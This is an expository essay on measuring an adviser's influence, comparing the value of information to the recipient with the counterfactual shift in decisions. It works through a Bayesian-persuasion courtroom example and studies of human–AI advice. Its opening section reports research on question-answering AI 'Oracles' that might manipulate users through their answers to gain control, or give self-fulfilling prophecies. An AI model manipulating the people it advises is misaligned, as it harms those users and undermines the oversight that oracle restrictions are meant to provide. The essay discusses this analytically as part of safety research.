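# Measuring an adviser's influence: the value of an answer to its recipient against the change it causes

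## Two things an answer does: help the recipient and change what happens

An adviser is a person or an AI system that gives an answer and takes no other action. The recipient reads the answer and then decides what to do. A radiologist who writes a report for a surgeon is an adviser, and so is a chatbot that tells a tenant whether a lease looks fair. The surgeon still chooses whether to operate and the tenant whether to sign, so the adviser affects what happens only through the recipient's decision.

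There are two natural ways to measure such an adviser's influence. The first is how much better the recipient's decisions turn out on average than they would have without the answer. The second is how different the recipient's actions and their consequences are from what they would have been. An answer often does well on both measures. A correct diagnosis, for example, helps the patient because it changes what the surgeon does. But in a well-known example from economics, an adviser who reports nothing false changes the decision in six cases out of ten and leaves the recipient no better off.

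The difference matters for AI because one long-standing proposal for making a powerful system safer is to let it only answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls such a system an Oracle and describes the restriction as a way to limit the impact of a potentially dangerous AI. The proposal relies on the fact, also set out in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017), that an Oracle can influence the world only through its user. However, Armstrong and O'Rourke expect that most Oracles would have a motive to gain control by manipulating users through their answers, and that very intelligent ones might do it well. A user's good intentions may not help much, since an Oracle can promise an end to poverty or disease as easily as a personal reward.

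Even an Oracle whose only goal is to answer correctly can have an incentive to influence events. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) models such a question-answering system with a graph that shows which variables affect which. People's responses to an answer can affect whether it turns out to be correct, so the system has an incentive to give a self-fulfilling prophecy, an answer that comes true because people acted on it. This result is about incentives in a model and is not evidence that any deployed system behaves this way, but it shows that a system forbidden to act can still influence events through its answers.

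An AI adviser's influence depends partly on how readily people bring it their questions. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of people who rely on language models for subjective personal questions, includes a preregistered experiment in which participants sent more messages about such questions to an AI than to a partner they believed was human. Participants who had earlier described AI in warmer and more positive metaphors also sent more of these messages, though this is a correlation. Neither finding measures how the answers changed anyone's choices, and measuring that requires definitions.

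### The terms of the comparison

The state is the fact that the recipient does not know and that the result of her decision depends on, such as whether the tumour is malignant or whether the defendant did it. Her prior is the probability she gives each state before hearing the answer, and her posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. The payoff is a number for how well things turn out for her, given what she did and the state.

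Bayes's rule links prior and posterior:

P(state | answer) = P(answer | state) × P(state) ÷ P(answer)

To get from the prior to the posterior with this rule, the recipient has to know how likely the adviser was to give this answer in each state, including the states in which it would be misleading. Recipients often don't know these probabilities. Economists call the full list of them a signal. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica 2019), a review of the field that grew out of the courtroom example below, gives the order of events. The adviser picks a signal and the recipient sees which one he picked. Chance then determines the state, and the answer is drawn using the signal's probabilities for that state. The recipient reads the answer, updates and acts.

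The value of information, or benefit, is the rise in the recipient's expected payoff that comes from having the answer before she decides. In symbols, with *s* for the answer, *a* for the action, ω for the state and *u* for the payoff:

Value of information = Σₛ P(s) · maxₐ E[u(a, ω) | s] − maxₐ E[u(a, ω)]

The second term is the best the recipient can expect if she acts on her prior alone. The first term is the best she can expect if she chooses her action after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers by their probability. If she updates correctly, the difference is never negative, because she can always ignore the answer and do what she would have done anyway.

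Real recipients sometimes believe things they should not. To account for this, the first term should use the action the recipient actually takes after each answer instead of the best action, with the payoff calculated from the true probabilities instead of the ones she believes. The benefit can then be negative. When she updates correctly, the two versions give the same number.

The counterfactual shift, or simply the shift, compares two probability distributions over the recipient's actions, one with the answer and one without it. The usual yardstick is the total variation distance:

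Shift = ½ Σₐ | P(a with the answer) − P(a without it) |

The total variation distance equals the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they never overlap. If the recipient has only two options, it is the size of the change in the probability of either one.

That formula leaves two choices open. The first is whether to compare verdicts alone or verdicts together with the state, which here is whether the defendant is guilty. Suppose a judge thinks guilt and innocence equally likely and tosses a coin to decide. She convicts half the time. If she is told the truth in every case, she still convicts half the time, so the distribution of verdicts is unchanged even though the answers have corrected half of them. Comparing the verdict and the state together reveals the change, because it shows how often guilty people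 go free and innocent people go to prison, with the answer and without it. The second choice is what to count as an outcome. A very coarse description, such as whether the verdict was just or unjust, can hide a large change in who goes to prison. The first problem does not arise in the example that follows, because without an answer the judge always does the same thing, but the second does.

### The judge and the prosecutor

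The example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which studies when one person can change another's action purely by controlling what she learns, even though she is rational and knows he is trying to influence her. A judge must convict or acquit a defendant. She gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict, which means convicting the guilty or acquitting the innocent, and 0 for an unjust one. The prosecutor gets 1 if she convicts and 0 if she acquits, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both start with a prior probability of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty.

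The prosecutor decides what investigation to run, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law obliges him to report the full result. In the working-paper version of *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) suggest reading the two possible reports as recommendations to acquit or to convict, which makes the prosecutor an adviser in the sense used here.

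With no answer, the judge has only her prior, and because innocence is more likely than guilt, she acquits everyone. She is right whenever the defendant is innocent, and her expected payoff is 0.7. This is the baseline for everything else, so its benefit and shift are both 0.

Suppose instead that the investigation reveals the whole truth. She convicts the 30 per cent who are guilty and acquits the rest, so her payoff is 1 and the benefit is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The probability of conviction rises from 0 to 0.3, so the shift is also 0.3, and every changed verdict corrects an error.

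The prosecutor can get twice as many convictions. He wants an investigation that reports "guilty" as often as possible while leaving the judge just willing to act on the report. For guilty defendants the choice is easy: the report should always be "guilty", since this both adds convictions and makes the report more credible. For innocent defendants, let *q* be the probability of a "guilty" report. By Bayes's rule the judge's posterior after such a report is

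0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7*q*)

and she will convict as long as this is at least one half. That holds as long as 0.7*q* is no more than 0.3, so the largest *q* the prosecutor can afford is 3/7. One can picture a blood-group test that matches every guilty defendant and also matches three innocent defendants in every seven.

Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. All 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones get the report "guilty", and the judge convicts all 60. The other 40, all innocent, get the report "innocent" and go free. The judge's posterior probability of guilt is 0.5 after a "guilty" report and 0 after an "innocent" one. These must average back to the prior (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3), which limits what honest persuasion can do. Her payoff is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7, the same as with no investigation, so the benefit is 0, while the shift is 0.6.

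The zero comes from two effects of equal size. Of the 60 verdicts that the investigation changed, 30 convicted guilty people and 30 convicted innocent people, all of whom would otherwise have gone free. These effects cancel for the judge, who counts both kinds of error equally, but presumably not for the 30 innocent people in prison. Recording only whether each verdict was just would show no shift, since 70 verdicts in 100 are just with or without the investigation.

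The fourth case extends the example and does not appear in the paper. In it, the adviser no longer has to report honestly and says "guilty" about every defendant, and the judge believes him completely. She convicts all 100, but only 30 of the convictions are just, so her payoff is 0.3 and the benefit is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The probability of conviction goes from 0 to 1, so the shift is 1, the largest possible.

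| Answer the judge gets | Probability she convicts | Her expected payoff | Benefit | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| The full truth | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The prosecutor's optimal honest investigation | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.6 |
| A believed lie that everyone is guilty (extension) | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 1.0 |

The truth, which is the most useful answer, changes the verdict in 30 cases out of 100, while the prosecutor's slanted investigation, which is useless to the judge, changes it in 60. Ranking the answers by shift would put the lie first and the slanted investigation above the truth, while ranking them by benefit would put the slanted investigation level with silence. The benefit in each row is never larger than the shift, because the payoff can change only when the verdict does.

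The lie works only because the judge is wrong about the adviser. If she knew that he said "guilty" about everyone, she would learn nothing from the word. Her posterior would stay at 0.3 and she would go on acquitting, so benefit and shift would both return to zero. Kamenica and Gentzkow make a related point at the end of their paper, that limited rationality may be at work if persuasion systematically harms the people it targets. A judge who believes the lie is certain of every verdict and would put her own payoff at 1. If asked how helpful the adviser had been, she would rate him as highly as possible.

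### How much hangs on the details

The benefit is exactly zero because of how the model breaks ties, but a small change to that rule would barely affect the result. At a posterior of one half the judge is indifferent between the two verdicts, and the model assumes that she then does what the prosecutor prefers. If she needed a little more than even odds to convict, he would have to run a slightly fairer test, for example by lowering the chance of a false "guilty" from 3/7 (about 0.43) to 0.42. Her posterior after a "guilty" report would then rise to about 0.505, she would convict 59.4 per cent of the time, and her payoff would be 0.706. The benefit would be 0.006 and the shift 0.594.

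The deeper reason for the low benefit is that the prosecutor gains nothing from convincing the judge more than barely enough to convict. If she were any more convinced, he could change the investigation so that she convicted more innocent defendants too. Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same pattern with a firm that decides how to let consumers try its product. The best trial for the firm splits consumers into those who are sure that the product is not for them and those who are just positive enough to buy. A car dealer who tells some customers to look elsewhere gains credibility with the rest, and he uses all of it to sell them cars. The firm captures all the consumer surplus, so consumers gain nothing from the trial, though many of them buy the product.

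The gap between benefit and shift is not always as wide as in the courtroom, even when the adviser has interests of his own. In another of their examples, a lobbyist decides whether to commission a study for a politician who wants the policy that is best for society. The lobbyist's own favourite policy is a weighted average of that policy and a fixed, more extreme target. He does best to commission a study that reveals everything if the socially best policy has more than half the weight, and no study if it has less. He does not gain by slanting the study in either case. The size of the gap depends on what the adviser gains from each change in the recipient's beliefs. The prosecutor gains from a slanted test because the judge faces a yes-or-no choice and he cares only what she decides.

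An answer's benefit also depends on what the recipient can do next, such as getting more information. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that a judge who has just heard "guilty" would benefit from even a little more evidence. At a posterior of 0.5, learning the truth would raise her payoff from 0.5 to 1, whereas at her prior of 0.3 it would raise it only from 0.7 to 1. After an "innocent" report she has nothing left to learn. So although the prosecutor's report doesn't improve her verdicts, it would help her choose which 60 files to reopen, provided that reopening a file costs something and that she has the means to do it.

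Kamenica argues that the courtroom assumptions are more realistic than they look, at least for courtrooms. The judge sees all the evidence because the prosecutor willingly shares whatever incriminates the defendant, and the Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) obliges him to disclose whatever helps the defence. Letting the prosecutor run further tests after the first changes nothing, since he could have planned them from the start as part of one larger investigation. And if no investigation could uncover the whole truth, one can redefine the state as the result of the best investigation available.

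These defences carry over only in part to an AI adviser. Redefining the state works anywhere, but chatbots have no built-in counterpart to *Brady*. The model also requires the recipient to know the signal, including how often this adviser gives this answer when it is false. Few people who ask a chatbot a question know this. Their position lies somewhere between the third and fourth rows of the table, and experiments are needed to determine where.

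One precaution listed in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* is to allow an Oracle to answer only "yes" or "no". The prosecutor's report in the example is already a single "guilty" or "innocent", yet honest reports changed 60 verdicts in 100, and lies changed all 100. When the decision itself is yes-or-no, limiting the length of the answer does not limit the shift.

There are four views on what to measure. The view closest to ordinary decision theory measures the benefit to the recipient, so the full truth scores best and the slanted investigation scores nothing. Another measures the shift in what happens, because 60 convictions where there would have been none is a large effect, whoever gains by it. A more cautious view measures the reachable range, which is the largest shift the adviser could have caused with any answer open to him. On this view, a prosecutor who happened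 to order a fair test would still count as able to move 60 verdicts. On the fourth view, whether the adviser gave the answer because it was true or because of the verdict it would produce matters more than any of these quantities.

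## The case for measuring the benefit to the recipient

People ask for advice to make better decisions, so an obvious way to judge an answer is by whether it helps them do so. The value of information measures this directly. It depends only on what the recipient gains by her own payoff, which might be money, health or a just verdict, so an answer doesn't score higher just for being long, fluent or convincing.

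Ronald Howard, an engineer who helped found decision analysis, gave the idea its modern form in 1966. He asked how much a decision-maker should pay, before acting, for a clairvoyant to reveal an uncertain quantity. His example was a company bidding for a contract. Suppose the work could cost the company anything from nothing to $1 million and the lowest rival bid could be anything from nothing to $2 million, with every value in each range equally likely. With no further information, the company does best to bid $1.25 million. It then wins three times in eight and makes $750,000 on average when it wins, so its expected profit is $281,250.

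If a clairvoyant told the company the lowest rival bid, the company would bid just below that figure whenever it was above $500,000, the average cost, and otherwise stay out. Its expected profit would double to $562,500, so the information is worth $281,250. Knowing its own cost, which is also uncertain, would be worth only about $10,400, because it would move the company's best bid only within a range of $1 million to $1.5 million.

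### Why a correct reasoner never expects to lose

The strongest argument for this measure is a guarantee that comes with it: a recipient who reasons correctly, and who can ignore an answer, never expects to lose by hearing it. The proof is short. Let *a*₀ be the action she would take without the answer. After hearing an answer *s*, she chooses the action with the highest expected payoff given *s*, so

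maxₐ E[u(a, ω) | s] ≥ E[u(a₀, ω) | s]

This is true for every answer she might hear, so it stays true when we average both sides over the possible answers, weighting each by its probability. The left side becomes her expected payoff with the advice. The right side becomes E[u(a₀, ω)], her expected payoff without it, because her expectations after each possible answer average to what she expected at the start. The value of information is the left side minus the right, so it cannot be negative.

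The proof assumes that the recipient knows the adviser's signal, that she is free to act as though she had heard nothing, and that hearing the answer does not in itself make her worse off. It also assumes that nobody else changes their behaviour because she has heard it, which rules out a seller who raises the price on learning that the buyer has had expert help. The guarantee holds only in expectation, so good advice can still turn out badly in a particular case.

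The proof is useful even when recipients don't meet these conditions. If advice lowers a recipient's average payoff, at least one of the conditions must have failed, so anyone investigating the harm can look for the cause by checking them.

### What a single answer is worth

Howard's quantity is an average over all the answers an adviser might give. To value one answer after the recipient has heard it, Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, compare the action she takes at her new belief *p* with the action she would have taken at her old belief *q*, using the new belief to judge both:

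v(p, q) = E_p[u(a*(p), ω)] − E_p[u(a*(q), ω)]

Here a*(q) is the best action at belief *q*, and E_p is the average under the probabilities in *p*. If the payoff is money, this is the highest price she could have paid for the answer without regretting the purchase. Averaging it over all possible answers gives the value of information.

The formula is simplest for a yes-or-no choice. Suppose the recipient acts if she gives a claim a probability of at least 0.5. In convenient units, an answer that takes her across this cutoff is worth the distance between the cutoff and her new belief, and an answer that leaves her on the same side is worth nothing. Moving her from 0.49 to 0.9 is worth 0.4, but moving her from 0.51 to 0.9 is worth nothing, since she would have acted anyway. Moving her from 0.49 to 0.51 reverses her decision but is worth only 0.01. The prosecutor's "guilty" report is worth nothing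 to the judge because it takes her exactly to her cutoff.

Researchers often want to say how informative an answer was without specifying a decision. Frankel and Kamenica work out which measures of information could be the value of news in at least one decision problem, and they call such measures valid. They prove that a measure is valid if and only if it has three properties:

- News that leaves the belief unchanged scores zero.
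- No news scores below zero.
- If the recipient is going to hear two pieces of news, the expected total score is the same whichever she hears first.

One common measure, the fall in entropy, lacks the second property. Entropy is a standard measure of uncertainty, and news can raise it. The judge who goes from 0.3 to 0.5 on hearing "guilty" becomes less sure of the answer.

Ordinary distance is a flawed measure of influence because the total depends on the order in which the news arrives. Suppose the recipient gives a claim even odds and will hear both a hint and the truth. The hint moves her belief to 0.25 or 0.75, with equal chances, and the truth moves it to 0 or 1. If she hears the truth first, her belief moves by 0.5 and the hint then adds nothing. If she hears the hint first, her belief moves by 0.25. The truth then moves it by another 0.25 if it confirms the hint, which happens three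 times in four, or by 0.75 if it contradicts the hint. The second move averages 0.375, for a total of 0.625. She ends up knowing the same thing and making the same choice either way, but her belief moves a quarter further when she hears the hint first.

Frankel and Kamenica show that every metric has this problem, so none can measure the benefit to the recipient. A metric is a measure of distance that is symmetric, is zero only between identical points, and never makes a detour shorter than the direct route. With a valid measure of benefit, the expected total is the same whether the recipient hears two pieces of news one after the other or both at once. Suppose that the hint takes her from 0.5 to 0.75 and that later news takes her back to 0.5. Any metric gives a positive distance for each move, but zero if she hears both pieces at once, because she ends where she started. Other sequences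 of news cannot offset this difference, because a detour is never shorter than the direct route, so the expected total is too large when the news comes in two parts.

The square of the distance is both symmetric and valid, so symmetry does not cause the problem. In the example with the hint, it gives 0.25 in either order. It is the benefit to a forecaster who reports a probability and loses the square of her error. It avoids the problem because it breaks the rule about detours. Going from 0 to 1 scores 1 in one step but only 0.5 in two equal steps. The KL divergence, which is not symmetric, is also valid. It is the benefit to a forecaster scored by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened.

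If we measure how far a belief moved with an ordinary distance (a metric), such as the total variation distance between the old belief and the new one, the result doesn't match the recipient's benefit in any decision. A few other measures of movement do match a benefit, but it is the benefit to a forecaster scored by a particular rule, and most people who ask for advice face some other decision.

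Small changes in belief are often worth nothing. Whitmeyer (2024) explains in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* that when the recipient has a limited number of actions, each action is best over a range of beliefs, so news that keeps the recipient within one range doesn't change the choice. A judge whose belief in the defendant's guilt moves between 0.2 and 0.4 acquits either way. But Whitmeyer also proves that even the first small amount of information has positive value in the form most useful for the decision, while in the least useful form it is worth nothing at almost every starting belief. For example, a report that reveals the truth in one case out of 100 and otherwise contains nothing is worth 0.003 to the judge, while a report that shifts her belief slightly in every case is worth nothing.

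### What an AI adds to what people already know

People who consult an AI usually know something about the question already, and a measure of the benefit has to take this into account. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, write *H* for the person's own information and *A* for the AI's signal. The joint value v(A, H) is the value of having both. The amount the AI adds is

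v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

The benefit to the recipient can be much larger or much smaller than the AI's value on its own. Suppose that a disease affects one person in 1,000, and that a doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. If one raises a flag and nothing is known about the other, the chance of disease is 6.5 per cent, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both raise a flag based on separate evidence, the chance is 83.1 per cent. The two signals together may therefore be worth a great deal even if each is worth almost nothing alone. The effect is smaller for Howard's bidder, where knowing both its own cost and the lowest rival bid is worth about $302,100 to the company, slightly more than the sum of their separate values.

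An AI that reads the same X-ray as an expert radiologist may be very accurate and still add almost nothing to what she knows, though it could help a novice. An AI's accuracy when working alone is therefore a poor guide to how much it will benefit a particular person.

The main result in Amin and colleagues' paper separates what an AI could add from what people make of it. For squared error and a family of similar losses,

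gain from the AI's advice = v(A | H) − cost of misuse

The gain is measured against the best decision the person could make alone, and the loss from misuse is the expected loss from taking the action she does instead of the ideal one. Advice makes her worse off exactly when the loss from misuse exceeds the gain. A person who reasons perfectly has no loss from misuse, so advice never makes her worse off.

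Amin and colleagues apply this to someone who treats the AI's advice as independent evidence when it partly rests on facts she already has, and so counts those facts twice. In their model, any AI helps her, however weak, if she already has less than half of its evidence, but a weak AI harms her if she already has more than half. For example, suppose that two thirds of the AI's evidence overlaps with hers, and that her prior and her own evidence are equally precise (precision is one divided by the variance). The AI then has to be at least two thirds as precise as her own evidence before she gains from it. If it is only one third as precise, her expected squared error rises from 0.500 to 0.510. If it is more than about 1.1 times as precise, she would do better to leave the decision to the AI. These thresholds are theoretical, and Amin and colleagues say that researchers still need to measure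 the overlap in real settings.

Researchers can rarely observe everything a person knows, so Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, treat her decisions as a record of the information she used. They estimate how well an ideal reasoner could do with only her decisions, and how well it could do if it also had the AI's predictions. The difference is the most that the AI's predictions could add to the information in her decisions.

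The researchers tested the measure in a preregistered experiment in which 421 people in the United States each estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, and then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's predictions. Each participant saw predictions from one of two AIs with almost the same accuracy (average errors of 14.3 and 14.5 per cent). The first AI used four features that participants could understand, such as the year of construction, and two more that the researchers had disguised with meaningless labels. The second used only the four familiar features, so its predictions gave people less information that they could not work out for themselves. By this measure, the first AI could reduce the average error by 4.6 percentage points and the second by only 2.0.

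People's errors fell by 6.24 points with the AI that had more to add and by 5.96 points with the other. This is the predicted order, but the difference is small and the uncertainty intervals overlap. (Both reductions are larger than the theoretical gains because the measure starts from an ideal correction of people's first estimates, which is more accurate than the estimates themselves.)

The way the researchers presented the predictions seems to have mattered more. Some participants saw a breakdown of each prediction, with highlights on the features where the AI had something to add. With the first AI, their errors fell by 6.94 points, compared with 5.88 for people who saw the breakdown without highlights and 5.96 for people who saw no explanation. With the second AI, errors fell by only 5.31 points for people who saw highlights. If the groups were of similar size, the overall averages imply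 that without highlights the second AI helped slightly more than the first, reducing errors by about 6.3 points compared with 5.9. People apparently benefited from the extra information in the first AI's predictions only when the highlights showed them where it was.

Guo and colleagues also applied the measure to an earlier study in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions held about 65 per cent of the value available in that task, people's own judgments about 15 per cent, and the judgments people made with the AI's help about 30 per cent. People therefore left more than half of the value in the AI's predictions unused. In other trials, people followed advice but gained nothing from it.

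### When the recipient has little at stake

One objection is that an answer can matter a great deal to other people while barely benefiting the recipient. Suppose a buyer is about to give a large contract to supplier A, which is worth 99 to her, because she thinks supplier B would be worth slightly less. An adviser then tells her, truthfully, that B would be worth 100, and she gives B the contract instead. The answer is worth 1 to her, but it may decide which supplier's factory stays open. Her benefit doesn't include the effects on the suppliers and their workers.

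The adviser in the example could also be dishonest. If B is really worth 98 and the adviser says 100, the buyer loses only 1. An adviser who wanted to direct business to B could do this to thousands of nearly indifferent buyers, and each would lose about 1 per cent. Measured by the benefit to recipients, this would look like slightly poor advice.

A defender of the measure can reply that the payoff should include the other people affected. Suppose the contract is worth 50 to whichever supplier gets it, and add this to the buyer's payoff. The total is 149 if A gets the contract and 150 if B does, so the answer is still worth 1, because B's gain cancels A's loss. The transfer affects the result only if someone gives the suppliers different weights. If A's 50 counts double because its town has no other employer, the total falls from 199 to 150 when the contract moves to B, and the adviser's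 truthful answer has done serious harm. The result now depends on a judgment about whose interests matter more, which the buyer may not share.

Widening the payoff also removes the guarantee that an honest answer to a perfect reasoner never has a negative value. The proof relies on the recipient choosing the action that is best by the payoff the measure uses. If she chooses by her own payoff and the measure uses a wider one, the value can be negative, as it is here. The wider payoff may well be the right one for a regulator, but it no longer measures the recipient's benefit.

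A defender could instead leave the payoff unchanged and accept that effects on third parties need a separate measure. This seems to me more consistent, but the defender must then concede that an adviser can have a large effect on the world while its benefit to its recipients is close to zero, or even positive.

### When advice replaces checking

The other objection concerns advice that leads a recipient to make worse decisions even though she reasons correctly. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study someone who hears an AI's advice, decides how much more to check, and then acts. They distinguish the payoff of her final action from her net payoff, which subtracts the cost of checking.

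In their example, a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient. With probability 0.3 the patient is low-risk, and treatment is worth 1. With probability 0.6 treatment is harmful and is worth −3. With probability 0.1 the patient is severely ill, and treatment is worth 3. Not treating is always worth 0. The doctor can run tests, whose cost is the expected reduction in her uncertainty, measured as entropy.

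Without AI, her best option is to run some imperfect tests. She then treats most of the severe patients, nearly half of the low-risk ones and very few of those whom treatment would harm. Now suppose that an AI tells her, with perfect accuracy, only whether the patient is severely ill. The table gives the results for 1,000 patients, using Chen and colleagues' probabilities.

| Patient's state | Number of patients | Payoff from treating one | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
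|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 300 | 1 | 133 | 0 |
| Treatment harmful | 600 | −3 | 9 | 0 |
| Severely ill | 100 | 3 | 86 | 100 |
| **Total payoff of the decisions** | | | **364** | **300** |

With the AI, the doctor treats every severely ill patient and harms nobody, but she stops treating the low-risk patients, who would have benefited. The payoff of her decisions falls by 17.6 per cent, from 0.364 to 0.300 per patient.

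She stops testing because the AI has ruled out severe illness, removing the best reason to test. Before, the tests could find severely ill patients, who gain 3 from treatment, and they also identified many low-risk patients. Now further testing could gain at most one third of a point on average, while testing until she was certain would cost 0.64. Chen and colleagues show that partial tests are not worthwhile either. Treating all of these patients without testing would be worse still, so she treats none of them.

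The doctor herself is better off with the AI. Her tests used to reduce her payoff by 0.244 per patient, leaving a net payoff of 0.120. With the AI, tests take nothing off it, and her net payoff is 0.300. Chen and colleagues prove that when the cost of checking is based on entropy, advice never lowers the net payoff of a recipient who reasons correctly, so the guarantee still holds as long as her effort counts as part of her payoff. But the low-risk patients who go untreated don't benefit from the time she saves. As with the contract, the person who decides is maximising something other than what matters to the people her decision affects.

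This reply doesn't work for every kind of cost. Chen and colleagues give another example with the same treatment payoffs but a different prior and AI signal, and a testing cost that depends on squared probabilities. There the payoff of the final decision falls from 1.113 to 0.863, and the doctor's net payoff falls from 0.629 to 0.496. This does not contradict the proof, because one of its conditions fails. The cost of a test depends on what the doctor believes before she runs it. Once she has heard the AI's answer, she can no longer ignore it and run the tests she would otherwise have run, at their old cost.

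None of this can happen when there are only two possible states. Chen and colleagues prove that advice then never lowers the expected payoff of the final decision, whatever the actions and payoffs are, as long as the cost of checking equals the expected fall in some measure of uncertainty. With two states, every belief is a point on a line between them, so advice can make the recipient check more or less but can't divert her from one question to another. For example, if a judge has only to decide between guilt and innocence and understands how the prosecutor's investigation works, his report can't lower the expected payoff of her decision, even if it leads her to investigate less herself. This result no longer holds with three states, and most practical questions have more than two possible answers.

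Making an AI more informative can leave patients worse off, even though an AI that identified all three states would raise the payoff in the treatment example from the 0.364 the doctor achieves alone to 0.600. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever some harmful signal exists, there is a way to make advice steadily more informative that first worsens decisions and only later improves them.

These results are about idealised reasoners, and Chen and colleagues leave it to experiments to show how often real advice has this effect. They recommend that audits of AI advice record people's final choices and how much testing, searching and verification they still do. Auditing only the doctor's workload would show a saving of 244 points per 1,000 patients, while auditing only the treatments would show a loss of 64.

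## The case for measuring how far the answer changes actions and outcomes

The benefit to the recipient leaves out other people the answer affects, such as the untreated patients and the supplier who loses the contract, and including them requires deciding whose interests matter more. Measuring the shift in the recipient's actions avoids this problem, because it doesn't require knowing what anyone prefers.

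The strongest argument for the measure, which has a short proof, is that the shift limits the harm an answer can do to the recipient and to everyone else. An adviser who rarely changes decisions can't do much damage through them, whatever the people affected care about.

### A limit on harm to everyone

Take any person whom the decision affects, such as the judge, the defendant or the victim of the crime. Let u(a, ω) be that person's payoff when the recipient takes action *a* in state ω, and let *R* be the difference between its highest and lowest values. Write p₁(a | ω) for the probability that the recipient takes action *a* in state ω if she has the answer, and p₀(a | ω) for the probability if she doesn't. In each state, the total variation distance between the two is

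TV(ω) = ½ Σₐ | p₁(a | ω) − p₀(a | ω) |

The inequality is

| change in expected payoff | ≤ R × Σ_ω P(ω) · TV(ω)

In words, an answer can't raise or lower anyone's expected payoff by more than *R* times the total variation distance, averaged over the states.

The proof starts with a single state ω. The answer makes some actions more likely and others less likely. The probabilities add up to 1 both with and without the answer, so the total gained equals the total lost, and each equals TV(ω). The actions that gain probability are worth at most the highest payoff, and those that lose it are worth at least the lowest, so the expected payoff rises by at most R × TV(ω). By the same reasoning, it falls by at most that amount. Averaging over the states, weighted by their probabilities, gives the inequality.

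No smaller limit on the gain in expected payoff would hold for everyone. For any change in behaviour, a recipient who gets 1 for taking an action that the answer made more likely in that state, and 0 otherwise, gains exactly the average total variation distance in expected payoff. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, list this property as an alternative definition of total variation, as half the largest difference between two distributions in the average value of any function that stays between −1 and 1.

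The courtroom example shows how the limit works. Without an answer, the judge acquits everyone, so the average over the states equals the shift given earlier. Payoffs run from 0 to 1, so *R* is 1.

| Answer the judge gets | Shift (the limit) | Change in the judge's payoff | Change in the prosecutor's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full truth | 0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| The prosecutor's optimal honest investigation | 0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
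| A believed lie that everyone is guilty | 1.0 | −0.4 | +1.0 |

The prosecutor wants convictions, and every changed verdict is a conviction, so his payoff always changes by the full shift. The judge's payoff reaches the limit only when she hears the truth.

The shift gives an upper bound on the benefit or harm to anyone but no lower bound, because a large shift can leave the judge exactly as well off as before. The buyer who switches from a supplier worth 99 to one worth 100 gains 1 from a shift of 1, and she would gain nothing if the two suppliers were equally good.

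The ceiling rises with *R*. If a wrong decision could kill 10,000 people, a shift of 0.001 still allows an expected loss of up to 10 lives.

### Overall probabilities or state by state

The inequality compares the recipient's actions within each state. As the coin-tossing judge showed, comparing overall probabilities can miss everything the answer did.

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and a recipient has to open one. Without an answer she guesses, and opens each door half the time. With a perfect answer she always opens the right door, but she still opens each door half the time. The overall shift in her actions is therefore 0, although her chance of winning has doubled from 0.5 to 1.

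The change is visible when each state is considered separately. Whichever door the prize is behind, the probability that she opens it rises from 0.5 to 1. The distance is therefore 0.5 in each state and 0.5 on average, which equals her gain.

The overall shift also depends on habits that don't affect her chance of winning. If she always opened the left door when she had no answer, she would still win half the time, but the perfect answer would now produce an overall shift of 0.5. The state-by-state shift would again be 0.5, the average of 0 when the prize is on the left and 1 when it is on the right.

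The overall shift can never be larger than the state-by-state shift, because changes in different states can cancel out in the overall shift. In the treatment example from Chen and colleagues, the doctor treats 228 patients in 1,000 without AI and 100 with it, an overall shift of 0.128. She stops treating 142 patients who were low-risk or whom treatment would have harmed and starts treating 14 others who are severely ill, so the state-by-state shift is 0.156.

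An auditor often can't find out the state, such as whether a defendant was guilty. But the auditor can calculate the overall shift from decision records alone, and this gives a minimum for the state-by-state shift. If the conviction rate rose by 30 points, the state-by-state shift was at least 0.3. Grouping cases by what the auditor can observe, such as the type of charge, raises the minimum closer to the true figure.

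The description of the state must also include everything that matters to the people affected. For example, a judge might convict half of all defendants at random until an adviser persuades her to convict exactly those born between January and June. If half of the guilty and half of the innocent were born in those months, the conviction rate in each group stays at one half. The shift is 0 if the state records only guilt, and 0.5 if it also records the month of birth. The auditor should use the second description because it matters to defendants that their birth month now decides the verdict.

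Even a state-by-state shift gives only the smallest share of decisions that the answer could have changed, because it is a total variation distance. As Gibbs and Su explain, the total variation distance between two distributions is the smallest probability that two random quantities with those distributions differ, over all the ways of pairing them. If the guesser follows an adviser who tosses his own coin, half the time she opens a different door from the one she would have chosen, but she opens each door with the same probability as before. The average payoff is also the same for anyone whose payoff depends only on the door and the prize.

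### Which distance to use

Machine-learning researchers often measure the difference between two distributions with the KL divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₐ P(a) · log( P(a) ÷ Q(a) )

It is in bits if the logarithm has base 2 and in nats if the logarithm is natural. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

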